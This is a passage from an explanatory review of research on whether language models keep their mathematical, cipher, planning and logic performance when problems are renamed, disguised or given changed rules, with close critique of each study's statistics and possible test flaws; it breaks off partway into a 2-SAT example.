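Kernel rewrites lowered accuracy by about 10 points on average across the 18 models, and renamings lowered it by about 2. Helpful names reduced accuracy by less than 1 point. Garbled names reduced it by about 5 points for each model in the table, a larger drop than new names caused for most models on grade-school problems. But Mirzadeh and colleagues renamed people, places and foods in those problems, while the new names here replace symbols used in the calculations.

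Hao and colleagues conclude that the gap does not close as models get stronger. Measured in points, this is right for the three models in the table, since the strongest lost the most on kernel rewrites. But the stronger models lost a smaller share of their original scores. On kernel rewrites, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19% of its original score, o3 lost 25% and Claude Opus 4 lost 48%. With garbled names, they lost 7%, 9% and 19%.

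Neither scale is obviously the right one. A model that starts at 26.5% can't lose more than 26.5 points, which limits the point drop of weak models. An alternative is to compare the odds of success (problems solved divided by problems failed). Kernel rewrites reduced these odds by 52% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 41% for o3 and 56% for Claude Opus 4, with no clear trend. The results show that strong models still lose accuracy, but whether they are less sensitive to the rewriting than weak models depends on the scale.

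Some of the failures on renamed problems were unusually short answers rather than full attempts at the mathematics. Hao and colleagues counted a solution as collapsed if it was shorter than 200 characters or less than a quarter as long as the model's correct solution to the original. Among the problems that Claude Opus 4 solved in the original but failed in a renamed version, collapses made up 63% of the failures with misleading names, 26% with garbled names and 1% with unrelated names. The collapsed answers might be refusals, abandoned attempts or cut-off output, none of which is good evidence about whether the model recognised the problem type.

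Contamination may also contribute. Kernel rewrites lowered scores by an average of 12.1 points on the 518 problems that Putnam-AXIOM also covers and 7.7 points on the other 533. Renaming lowered them by an average of 2.7 and 1.8 points, respectively. Larger drops on the Putnam-AXIOM problems would be expected if those problems were more familiar from training data. But Gulati and colleagues chose problems that had, or could be given, a single answer that a computer could check, so the two groups also differ in the kind of problem and probably in how leniently they were graded.

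Renaming also lowered accuracy on much easier problems. Hao and colleagues applied two of the renamings to ALG514, a set of algebra word problems. Accuracy fell from 93.6% to 90.9% with unrelated names and to 89.3% with garbled ones, and both drops were statistically significant. With garbled names, 35 answers changed from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right.

### Comparing solutions and supplying an opening

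To study how the failures arise, Hao and colleagues compared each model's solutions before and after renaming. They took the problems a model had solved in the original form and divided them by whether it also solved the renamed version. They then restored the original names and measured vocabulary overlap as the number of distinct words or symbols found in both solutions divided by the number found in either.

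A model's solution to the renamed problem was more similar to its solution to the original when it got the renamed problem right than when it got it wrong. The difference averaged 0.75 standard deviations and was in the same direction for all 18 models and all four renamings. Comparing with the reference solution instead of the model's original solution reduced the difference to 0.23 standard deviations. For kernel rewrites, the reference solution is the only sensible comparison because the mathematics has changed.

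Hao and colleagues interpret the pattern for renamed variables as a sign that the model loses track of what each name stands for and departs from an approach it can carry out. The comparison is consistent with this and does not need a language model to judge similarity. But a wrong solution will usually differ from a right one whatever caused the error, so a right and a wrong attempt at the unchanged problem might differ just as much.

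In a second experiment, Hao and colleagues took problems that four of the models had solved in the original but failed after rewriting, and asked the models to try again. The models got either no help, the opening of their own correct solution to the original with the new names substituted, or the opening of the reference solution to the rewritten problem. The openings stopped at the first displayed equation or formula, and a filter removed anything that might give away the conclusion. The table shows the percentage of failures that became successes.

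| Rewrite | No help | Own opening | Reference opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful names | 26.7% | 31.4% | 44.1% |
| Unrelated names | 22.8% | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| Misleading names | 24.8% | 30.1% | 37.6% |
| Garbled names | 23.6% | 22.7% | 35.3% |
| Kernel rewrite | 15.8% | not applicable | 23.3% |

When given the reference opening, models solved 35% to 44% of the renamed problems they had previously failed, 12 to 19 points more than when asked again without help. They solved 23% of the kernel rewrites they had failed, a gain of about 7 points. Hao and colleagues infer that renaming mostly disrupts the link between names and quantities, while kernel rewrites reveal a deeper difficulty in transferring a proof plan.

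The percentages make the contrast between the two kinds of failure look more certain than it is. Among cases tried both with and without the reference opening, the opening produced a net gain of 62 successes in 409 renaming cases (15 percentage points) and 9 in 116 kernel cases (8 points). The standard error of the difference between these gains is between four and five points, so chance could plausibly account for it. The openings for renamed problems also come from published solutions written by experts, while those for kernel rewrites come from solutions that a language model generated along with the problems.

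It is also unclear why the reference opening helps with renamed problems. If the names are the main obstacle, a model should benefit from its own earlier opening, which uses the new names correctly and starts an approach that worked. Yet models given their own openings did not do significantly better than models given no help. When Hao and colleagues read 12 pairs of openings, they found that the reference contributed mathematical ideas, such as the form of the answer, a good choice of coordinates or the decision to use Lagrange multipliers (a method for finding a maximum under a constraint). Such hints might help with any hard problem that a model can almost solve alone. One could test this by giving the same openings to models that had solved an unchanged problem once and then failed it on a rerun.

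Length doesn't explain the advantage of the reference openings, which were slightly shorter on average than the models' own (491 characters compared with 546). The weakest of the four models, GPT-4o mini, did better with its own opening under every renaming. Hao and colleagues suggest that it could not continue from the reference solutions because they were written in a denser style.

The small gain in the kernel results is similarly puzzling. If a model fails because it doesn't see that a known plan applies, the start of that plan should help a lot. Most kernel failures may happen later, while the model is carrying out the plan, or the opening may often stop before the plan becomes clear. For the buoy, an opening that ends at the formula for the surface area would contain nothing about eliminating a variable.

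Telling the model to restore familiar names tests more directly whether names are the obstacle. In a trial on 100 garbled problems, a short instruction to do this raised o3's accuracy from 48% to 58%. A longer instruction, which also asked for a written summary of the renaming, raised it to 53%. Neither improvement was statistically significant, but the first is large enough to justify a bigger trial.

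### Harder and faulty rewrites

The buoy example suggests that kernel rewrites may often just be harder than the originals. Hao and colleagues tested this by looking only at the 537 pairs judged equal in difficulty. The kernel drop on these pairs was 3.43 points, compared with about 10 on the whole set, which implies a drop of about 16 points on the remaining 514 pairs. Much of the overall drop therefore comes from pairs that aren't matched in difficulty.

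The largest drop from any renaming on the matched pairs was 2.03 points. Kernel rewrites still lowered scores the most, but by a margin of 1.4 points. On the whole set, they lowered scores by about 8 points more than the average renaming did. The smaller margin on the matched pairs is much weaker evidence for the claim that transferring a proof plan is the models' main weakness.

Some rewrites may also be faulty. Hao and colleagues describe in detail four problems that o3 solved in their original form but failed as kernel rewrites. All four are questionable evidence that o3 failed to transfer a plan.

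The clearest case concerns three infinite series:

u = 1 + x³/3! + x⁶/6! + …

v = x + x⁴/4! + x⁷/7! + …

w = x²/2! + x⁵/5! + x⁸/8! + …

The original problem is to prove that u³ + v³ + w³ − 3uvw = 1. This is true because the left-hand side has derivative zero and equals 1 at x = 0. The rewrite changes the first term of u from 1 to 2, and the task becomes proving that the same expression equals 8. The expression equals 8 at x = 0 but about 8.008 at x = 1. The original approach fails because the derivative is no longer zero. The rewrite passed two unanimous rounds of judging even though the statement to be proved is false.

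Another original problem asks for the length of the curve y² = x³ between two points. The rewrite uses a different curve and asks for the length of the "segment" with two given endpoints. o3 calculated the straight-line distance, about 0.475, and was marked wrong because the expected answer was the length along the curve, about 0.479. Hao and colleagues say that o3 lost sight of what "length" meant, but "segment" usually means a straight line segment in mathematics, so the wording at least allows o3's reading.

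In the third example, the original offers a choice between a problem about determinants and one about quadratic polynomials. o3 chose and solved the polynomial problem. The rewrite is based only on the determinants, so it tested o3 on a plan o3 had never used. The remaining example moves a hanging-chain problem from two dimensions to n dimensions. It refers to "the" hyperplane through a point perpendicular to another hyperplane, but in three or more dimensions there are many such hyperplanes. o3's answer also contains a false claim about symmetry, so the failure seems to come from both the model and the question.

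These examples show that the checks let errors through, but they don't give an error rate for the whole set. They come from cases in which o3 solved the original and failed on the rewrite, and faulty rewrites are more likely to end up in that group. Comparing graders wouldn't reveal these errors either. Models from three companies agreed on at least 49 of 50 solutions, but graders that all work from the same faulty question and reference can agree and be wrong.

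Faulty rewrites also distort the comparison between strong and weak models. Suppose 5% of the kernel rewrites were unsolvable. Gemini 2.5 Pro would lose about 4 points from this alone, while Claude Opus 4 would lose only about 1, because it solves far fewer of the originals. Errors in the test can therefore make the drop in points appear to persist, or even grow, as models improve.

### How much of the loss rate is noise

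With helpful names, the loss rate over all models was about 30%, but accuracy dropped by less than 1 point, so the models must have gained nearly as many problems as they lost. Random variation between runs is a much simpler explanation for this than helpful names, such as "radius" for a radius, doing almost as much harm as good.

Renaming does not change the wording of some problems, such as the buoy problem, and these show how variation between runs affects the results. Each model answered each question only once in the main experiment, so there is no baseline from repeated runs to compare with the loss rates.

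In the rescue experiment, the models solved 23% to 27% of the renamed problems they had first failed when they tried again without help, so at least some of the failures were not stable. If renaming had no effect and each of these problems were a coin toss, the models should have solved about half on the second attempt. A recovery rate of a quarter could still be due to chance alone, but only if the models typically had about a one-in-four chance of solving such a problem on any attempt and had been lucky on the original version. The data can't distinguish this from a real but modest effect of the new names.

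Kernel failures were more persistent, with only 16% recovered. This is consistent with a real increase in difficulty, but models would also fail an impossible problem every time.

This noise affects the accuracy drop less, and a drop of 5 points over 1,051 problems is hard to attribute to chance. Garbled names therefore do seem to lower these models' accuracy, but by much less than a loss rate of 30% or more would suggest.

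### Revised claims and a newer model

The interpretation of PutnamGAP has changed since 2025. Earlier versions described the kernel rewrites mainly as problems with new constants and expressions, and treated the drops in accuracy as a possible sign of memorised training data. They also combined the results into a single robustness score that gave extra weight to problems where a model's answer went from right to wrong. In the October 2026 version, Hao and colleagues instead emphasise the change of mathematical setting, and advise against combining renamings and kernel rewrites in one score because models may fail on them for different reasons.

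The main results reported for o3 have hardly changed. The 2025 abstract of *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, still used in the ICLR 2026 conference listing, gives o3's score as 51.5% on the original problems, with drops of 4.7 points for renaming and 12.9 for kernel rewrites. But one passage in an early version gave an original score of 48.8% and a kernel drop of 10.3 points. The paper's argument also no longer relies on an early analysis of errors. In that analysis, faulty logic accounted for roughly three fifths of wrong answers whichever version of a problem the models received, which gives little support to the idea that renamings and kernel rewrites cause different kinds of failure.

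The current version adds a test of a more recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its accuracy dropped by 11.8 points with garbled names and 23.7 points with kernel rewrites, both larger drops than any model in the table above had. With only 100 problems, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. Some answers are missing. If the model ran out of time or space more often on the rewritten problems, counting those cases as failures would exaggerate the drop, while leaving them out could understate it.

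## Familiar tasks under changed rules

A test can keep a problem's wording almost the same and change one rule that people take for granted, such as counting in tens, instead of changing the names and setting. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this with 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, chess and drawing. They call the usual rule the default condition and the changed one the counterfactual condition. The general procedure is the same under both, so a model that has learned it should do about equally well, while one that has memorised answers, or a shortcut that only works under the usual rule, should do worse under the counterfactual condition.

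Wu and colleagues treat a task as a function f that turns an input x into an output y under background assumptions w. When the task is addition, x is a pair of numbers and w includes the number base. They test generalisation by keeping f the same and changing w, whereas most tests use new inputs.

The models tested were from early 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and a version of Google's PaLM-2. All are now several generations old, and none was a reasoning model.

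### One sum in two bases

The left-hand digit of a two-digit number counts tens in base 10 and nines in base 9, where the only digits are 0 to 8. The table shows 27 + 45 worked out in both bases.

| Step | Base 10 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the right-hand digits | 7 + 5 makes twelve | 7 + 5 makes twelve |
| Split the total | One ten and two | One nine and three |
| Write and carry | Write 2, carry 1 | Write 3, carry 1 |
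| Add the left-hand digits and the carry | 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 | 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 |
| Answer | 72 | 73 |

Converting to base 10 confirms the second answer. In base 9, 27 means 25 and 45 means 41. Their sum is 66, which is seven nines plus three, written 73 in base 9.

Giving the base-10 answer, 72, to an addition problem in base 9 would be false recognition, and failing to see that column addition still works would be missed recognition. A wrong answer can also come from an arithmetic error.

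Wu and colleagues used 1,000 two-digit sums in each base. Outside base 10, they kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, so a model that added in base 10 anyway would score zero. Every base-9 sum therefore involves a carry, while about a quarter of ordinary two-digit sums don't. However, GPT-4 was almost perfect in base 10, so carrying itself was not its problem.

### Checking that the model has understood the rule

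A model might also fail because it misread or overlooked the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check to each task, an easier question whose answer depends on which rule applies. For addition, they asked which number comes after a given one. In base 9, 20 comes after 18.

The table shows GPT-4's results when the prompt told it to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Accuracy, usual rule | Accuracy, changed rule | Comprehension check, changed rule |
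|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 16 | 98.2% | 74.0% | 100% |
| Predicting a program's output | Positions in a list start at 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Placing objects in a room | Compass directions rotated by 180° | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |

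Base 16 is the clearest of these cases, since GPT-4 passed the whole check and its accuracy still fell 24 points. Its 90% score on the base-9 check is less reassuring than it looks, because only half of the 200 questions required a carry. If all 20 errors were on those questions, GPT-4 got a fifth of them wrong.

In the programming task, the models worked with an invented language that is identical to Python except that it counts positions from 1 instead of 0. Position 4 in "qrstu" is therefore "t" rather than "u". GPT-4 got about 9% of one-line checks of this rule wrong. A real program may look up positions many times, and at that error rate about a dozen lookups would be enough to produce the drop in accuracy from 73.5% to 24.8%. The result is therefore compatible with a model that can apply the new rule but does so unreliably.

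The check for the room task is weaker still, because the model only has to restate the coordinates for north, south, east and west, which it can copy from the prompt. GPT-4 then placed all three objects correctly only 9% of the time. Random placement would succeed about 17% of the time, which suggests that GPT-4 often stuck to the usual directions rather than guessing. PaLM-2, a weaker model on most of the tasks, scored 84% with the usual directions and 91% with the rotated ones.

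Half of the openings in the chess task were legal, so GPT-4's accuracy of 53.6% is close to chance. It could name the new starting squares every time, but it couldn't reliably work out which moves they allowed. For instance, a player can't open by moving a knight to f3 after the knights and bishops swap places, because the nearest knight starts on f1 and can only jump to e3 or g3.

### Reciting and reasoning together

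Wu and colleagues infer that some skill carries over from the usual rule to the changed one, and that reciting and reasoning lie on a continuum. On most tasks, the models that did better under the usual rule also did better under the changed one. The same held for different versions of a task, such as sums with more digits. Four models are a small sample for a correlation, and PaLM-2's results in the room task go against it. But GPT-4's scores on most of the changed tasks were too high to come from recitation alone.

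Performance also depended on how familiar the changed rule was. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, and all four models generally did better in them than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. In the room task, GPT-4 scored 71% when only north and south changed places. Some plotting software uses this arrangement, so it is probably more common in training data than the rotations.

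As further evidence of memorisation, Wu and colleagues point out that GPT-4's accuracy fell more slowly in base 10 than in other bases as the numbers grew longer. With four-digit numbers, it scored 83.4% in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9. However, a constant error rate per column would also reduce accuracy on longer sums. A four-digit sum has twice as many columns as a two-digit one, so the expected accuracy is the two-digit accuracy squared. In base 9, GPT-4 scored 38.6% with two-digit numbers, which predicts 14.9% with four-digit numbers, close to the observed 14.6%. In base 16, the same calculation predicts 55%, but GPT-4 scored only 9.1%, so a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation.

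Giving a model worked examples helps to show whether it failed to adapt a procedure or to carry it out. With one example in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy on sums in base 8 rose from 60.2% to 97.3%. In base 9, sixteen examples raised it from 38.6% to 88.4%. These gains suggest that many of the original errors came from failing to adapt the procedure without help. The remaining errors look more like faulty execution. Wu and colleagues doubt that more examples would close the gap, because the improvement was levelling off.

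### Ciphers with common and rare shifts

Changing the number base might make a task harder, since base 11 needs an extra digit and sums in base 9 are sometimes longer. A shift cipher largely avoids this problem. The writer moves every letter forward by a fixed number of places in the alphabet, going back to "a" after "z", and the reader moves it back. The algorithm is the same for all 25 possible shifts, but some shifts appear much more often in print. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers.

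In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 decode shift ciphers, using 100 ordinary English sentences for each shift. They gave the shift and an example in every prompt, but didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning.

| Shift | "stay" in the cipher | Sentences GPT-4 decoded correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tubz | 82% |
| 2 | uvca | 2% |
| 3 | vwdb | 76% |
| 13 | fgnl | About 50% |

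GPT-4 scored below 3% on every shift other than 1, 3 and 13. These three are also the most common in C4, a large collection of internet text that McCoy and colleagues used as a stand-in for the training data. A shift of 2 requires less counting than a shift of 3, so difficulty can't explain the pattern. Frequency in C4 doesn't fully explain it either, because a shift of 13 is by far the most common there, yet GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents than C4.

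The prompt names the type of problem, so GPT-4 didn't have to identify the shift cipher itself. These failures show that it could decode a shift of 3 without being able to decode shifts in general. Its wrong answers could still be fluent English. When "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The first four words have the right lengths, but most of the rest seems to be invented.

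How likely the answer is as English text also affects accuracy. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences with swapped and shuffled words. It correctly encoded only 21% of the ordinary sentences, even though encoding and decoding are the same operation at this shift, since two shifts of 13 go once round the alphabet. The gap between decoding and encoding therefore can't come from recognising one type of problem and missing another.

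Two further comparisons help to separate the effects of frequency and difficulty. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32%. Alphabetical order comes up about 150 times as often in C4. Ascending and descending numerical order come up about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% on the first and 80% on the second, so reversing an order is not hard in itself.

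The other comparison used the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. GPT-4 applied it correctly 33% of the time, but never succeeded with a similar formula, multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. It also did significantly better on the first formula when the prompt mentioned temperatures, although the prompt stated the calculation either way. McCoy and colleagues used numbers above 500 that weren't multiples of ten, so memorised conversions are an unlikely explanation. The familiar label seems to have helped GPT-4 carry out a method it had already been given.

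### What changed with reasoning training

OpenAI's o1-preview, the first version of its reasoning model o1, did much better on rare versions of these tasks. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested the model on five pairs of common and rare tasks, including ciphers with shifts of 13 and 12, and found similar accuracy within each pair. On acronyms, for example, the model scored 100% when joining the first letters of a list of words and 99.9% when joining the second letters.

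Scores this high could hide a remaining weakness, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When the encoded sentences were less likely English, o1-preview did better on ciphers with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. When all the words in a list began with "i", it did better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. Accuracy also still depended on how likely the answer was. On ciphers, it ranged from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely.

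For ciphers and acronyms, o1-preview used far more reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) on the rare version than on the common one, even where its accuracy was nearly the same. For the other three pairs of tasks, it used about the same number on both versions. A plausible explanation is that o1-preview had to work out the rare cipher letter by letter but could partly recall the common one, a shift of 13. This can't be confirmed, because OpenAI disclosed the number of reasoning tokens but not the reasoning itself.

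A brief search found no full re-run of either set of tasks on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, although several papers include some of the same tasks. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), a paper on generating better instructions for models, compares several cipher shifts and includes two reasoning models, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Its instructions helped most with the less common shifts, possibly because they explained how to wrap around from one end of the alphabet to the other. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reuses addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 as one of its tests.

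*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that small models trained by reinforcement learning score much lower on a test whose rules contradict known facts. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 74.8% on an ordinary test and 41.2% on the one with changed rules, while a model with 3 billion fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The paper concludes that the models recite what they know instead of applying the new rules. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the result is weak evidence of how the best current models would do.

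### Slips in execution and the comparison with people

Other cipher tests show that a model can describe the right method and still give the wrong answer. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. It correctly explained that each letter moves back three places, then answered "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but the first should be "rakibo". The model seems to have switched to a real English word after two correct letters. In another example, GPT-4o wrote out every letter and got the right answer.

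*CipherBank* (2025) tests language models, including reasoning models, on decoding ciphers and sorts their errors by type. When one model decoded text with each letter shifted by 13 places, only 1.4% of its errors were failures of reasoning, while 38% were wrongly decoded names and 27% were missing or extra letters. A model can therefore score low on a cipher almost entirely because of slips rather than failures of reasoning.

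People might also find unfamiliar rules harder. Most adults have practised addition in base 10 for years and have never added in base 9, so they would probably be slower and make more mistakes in base 9. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse under time pressure, but expect them to manage if they have enough time to think and revise. They didn't test this. If they are right, o1-preview's results on the easier ciphers are roughly what one would expect of a careful person, since it was about as accurate on the rare shift but needed more work to get there.

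The closest human data come from letter puzzles with a rearranged alphabet, on which people made mistakes but still outperformed GPT-4. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), GPT-4 reached roughly human accuracy once it could run code to count positions in the alphabet. Much of the gap on these puzzles therefore seems to have come from difficulty with counting rather than from failing to see the pattern.

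## Planning and logic problems in disguised words

The experiments in base 9 kept the words of a task and changed one of its rules. With planning problems, a writer can do the reverse, replacing every meaningful word and keeping all the rules. A planning problem has a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted actions. Its solution is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal, and a program can check any proposed plan step by step.

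### One action in two vocabularies

Blocksworld is a classic planning problem about rearranging blocks on a table with a hand that holds one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. Mystery Blocksworld gives unrelated names to all four actions and to the predicates, which are the facts that describe a situation, such as a block being on the table. The table shows picking up block A in both versions.

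| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pick up A | Attack A |
| Must be true before | A is clear (nothing is on top of it), A is on the table, the hand is empty | Province A, Planet A, Harmony |
| Becomes true | The hand is holding A | Pain A |
| Becomes false | All three facts that had to be true before | All three facts that had to be true before |

Suppose block B is on top of block C, and the goal is to put C on B. In plain words, the solution is to unstack B from C, put down B, pick up C and stack C on B. In the disguised wording, the same steps are to feast B from C, succumb B, attack C and overcome C from B. Another version uses random strings, such as "u64y1a9apusmslxb" for picking up a block.

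The plain and disguised problems are strictly isomorphic, and the disguise does not make any arithmetic or algebra harder. A classical planner, which searches for plans using only the formal rules, treats them as the same problem. The computer scientist Drew McDermott introduced such disguises to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs did not depend on knowledge of particular subjects (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*).

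The English prompts used with language models give a slightly less controlled comparison than the formal problems, because the plain prompts explain the rules in ordinary sentences while the disguised ones list the facts before and after each action. This difference can't explain much of the drop. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 both versions in the same formal notation, it solved 106 of 600 plain problems and only 3 disguised ones.

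### From GPT-4 to o1

In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) repeated the test on newer models, including o1-preview and o1-mini. The table combines the two studies' results on 600 problems with three to five blocks, described in English without a worked example. A dash means neither study gives a result.

| Model | Plain | Unrelated words | Random strings | Cost per 100 problems |
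|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% | 0% | $1.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0% | – | $0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% | – | – |
| o1-mini | 57% | 19% | – | $3.69 |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% | 37% | $42.12 |

The 2023 study concluded that GPT-4's successes on plain problems probably came from pattern matching, since reasoning should still work when the names change. In the first of two further experiments, a checking program pointed out the errors in GPT-4's failed plans and let it try again up to 15 times. GPT-4 eventually solved 41 of 50 plain problems but only 5 of 50 disguised ones, so most of its failures on disguised problems were not slips it could fix once they were pointed out.

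When the prompt explained that the problem was about stacking blocks and translated every disguised name, GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems. Failure to recognize the problem type can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt had identified it. GPT-4 also had to use the translation while planning and convert its answer back, and it apparently couldn't combine these tasks reliably.

The o1 models were the first to do well on disguised problems. Valmeekam and colleagues created the random-string disguise in case the original had leaked into o1-preview's training data. They also made the prompt more explicit, so the drop from 53% with the original disguise to 37% with random strings may not come from the names alone. With random strings, o1-preview wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible, a mistake it never made on the plain problems.

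Longer plans lowered o1-preview's accuracy more than the disguise did. It solved 24% of 110 plain problems with 6 to 20 blocks, all needing at least 20 steps. The words were still familiar, so the model seems to have failed to carry out long plans rather than to recognise the problem. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all the smaller problems in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds on the plain ones and 111 seconds on those with random strings.

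### Later reasoning models

By 2026, the best reasoning models could solve much larger problems, whether or not the words were disguised. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains (families of problems with the same rules), including Blocksworld, lift control and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The Blocksworld problems had between 5 and 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps. In the disguised versions, random strings replaced the names of all actions, predicates and objects. Each model had one attempt at each problem and couldn't use other software.

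| Solver | Plain, of 360 | Disguised, of 360 | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 5.6 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 17.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 5.3 points |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 14.7 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 8.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 3.9 points |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more plain problems than Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the tracks at the 2023 planning competition, and nearly as many disguised ones. It also had the smallest drop from plain to disguised problems of any model in the table. But Gemini 3 Pro had a larger drop than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the drop did not shrink with every new Gemini model.

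The unchanged problems were not rerun to measure how much scores vary by chance. Some scores rose under the disguise, although random strings can't have given the models any useful information. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, solved 30 of the 45 delivery problems in their original wording and 34 in disguise. Its overall loss of 14 problems could also be chance if more than about 50 of the 360 results changed, counting both gains and losses.

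Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer reasoning for the disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so some of its remaining failures may come from running out of tokens. The classical planners typically needed seconds on a single processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gibibytes of GPU memory to run.

### What the names contribute

People also use names to work out what an action does. Anyone who reads "pick up" expects the hand to be full afterwards, but if the same action is called "attack", they have to look up its effect. A drop in performance on disguised problems therefore shows that a solver relies on the meanings of words, but it doesn't show that the solver can't plan.

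No human results are available for the disguised problems. Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people one plain Blocksworld problem each, and 39 found a valid plan. People would probably do worse on the disguised version, at least without pencil and paper. The reply about useful names is strongest for models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lose some accuracy but still solve most of the problems they could solve in plain words. It is less convincing for GPT-4, whose accuracy fell almost to zero and stayed low even when the prompt supplied the meanings of the disguised words.

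The choice of replacement names can also affect accuracy. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 300 four-block puzzles using 15 different sets of names. The model solved 96% of the plain puzzles and 35% of those with the original Mystery names. Its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% across the different sets of names.

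All of these sets remove the helpful names, so the differences in performance must come from the replacement names. QwQ-32B did worst with names that suggested another coherent activity, such as gardening or a court case, or a pair of opposite actions, such as "open" and "close". It did better when the names had little to do with each other. This resembles false recognition at the level of single words, because the model seems to have trouble ignoring the names' usual meanings.

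The effect also appears when only some of the names change. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, a conventional model from 2024, on 40 Blocksworld problems, replacing a growing share of the names with meaningless ones.

| Share of names replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 67.5% | 62.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 40.0% |

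The last two figures differ by a single problem, so the small rise is not meaningful. The model's 40% with every name replaced is far above the near-zero scores of earlier conventional models, but many of these problems were easy. In the larger set from which the 40 problems were drawn, half could be solved in four steps or fewer, and in about 12% the goal was already met at the start. Miscopied action names also counted as failures, so part of the decline may reflect difficulty copying meaningless strings rather than difficulty planning.

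### Identifying the domain or solving it afresh

A model can solve a disguised problem by identifying it as Blocksworld, translating the names and using a method it already knows. It can also work out what each action does and search for a sequence that reaches the goal, without identifying the domain. Only the first approach shows that the model has recognised a familiar problem type.

QwQ-32B seems to have solved disguised Blocksworld problems both by recognizing the domain and by working through the actions. With one set of names, made of random strings, it named Blocksworld and reasoned for only about 2,000 tokens. With the other sets, Kharlapenko and colleagues did not see it name the domain, and its successful solutions typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens. It first examined the actions one by one, then usually began to chain them together after about 7,000 tokens.

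A model that identifies Blocksworld when random strings replace the usual words may still be responding to surface features. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that some version of Mystery Blocksworld was in the training data, so the model may have learned that a puzzle with four strangely named actions is usually Blocksworld. Its success may therefore not be expert recognition, even though the random strings seem to leave only the relations between the actions as clues.

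In a broader test using the eight domains of Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four domains in its written reasoning and never identified the other four. It recognised Sokoban, for example, from the structure of a grid with objects to push.

| Domains | Plain, of 180 | Disguised, of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport) | 104 | 97 |
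| Never identified (Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner) | 141 | 134 |

The net loss was seven problems in each group, so Gemini 3.1 Pro did not need to name a domain to do well in it. The comparison is imperfect because the domains differ in difficulty and a model might use a familiar method without naming its source. Still, the results suggest that a strong reasoning model can work out problems it doesn't recognize, though this takes much more computation. A high score on disguised problems is therefore better evidence of planning ability than of recognition.

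### Wording and structure in logic problems

Blocksworld disguises change the words and leave the difficulty alone. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, varied both, using a type of logic problem called 2-SAT. Each problem is a list of clauses of the form "this or that", and the task is to decide whether they can all be true together. For example, these four can't:

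- not a, or b
- not a, or not b
- a, or c
- a, or not c

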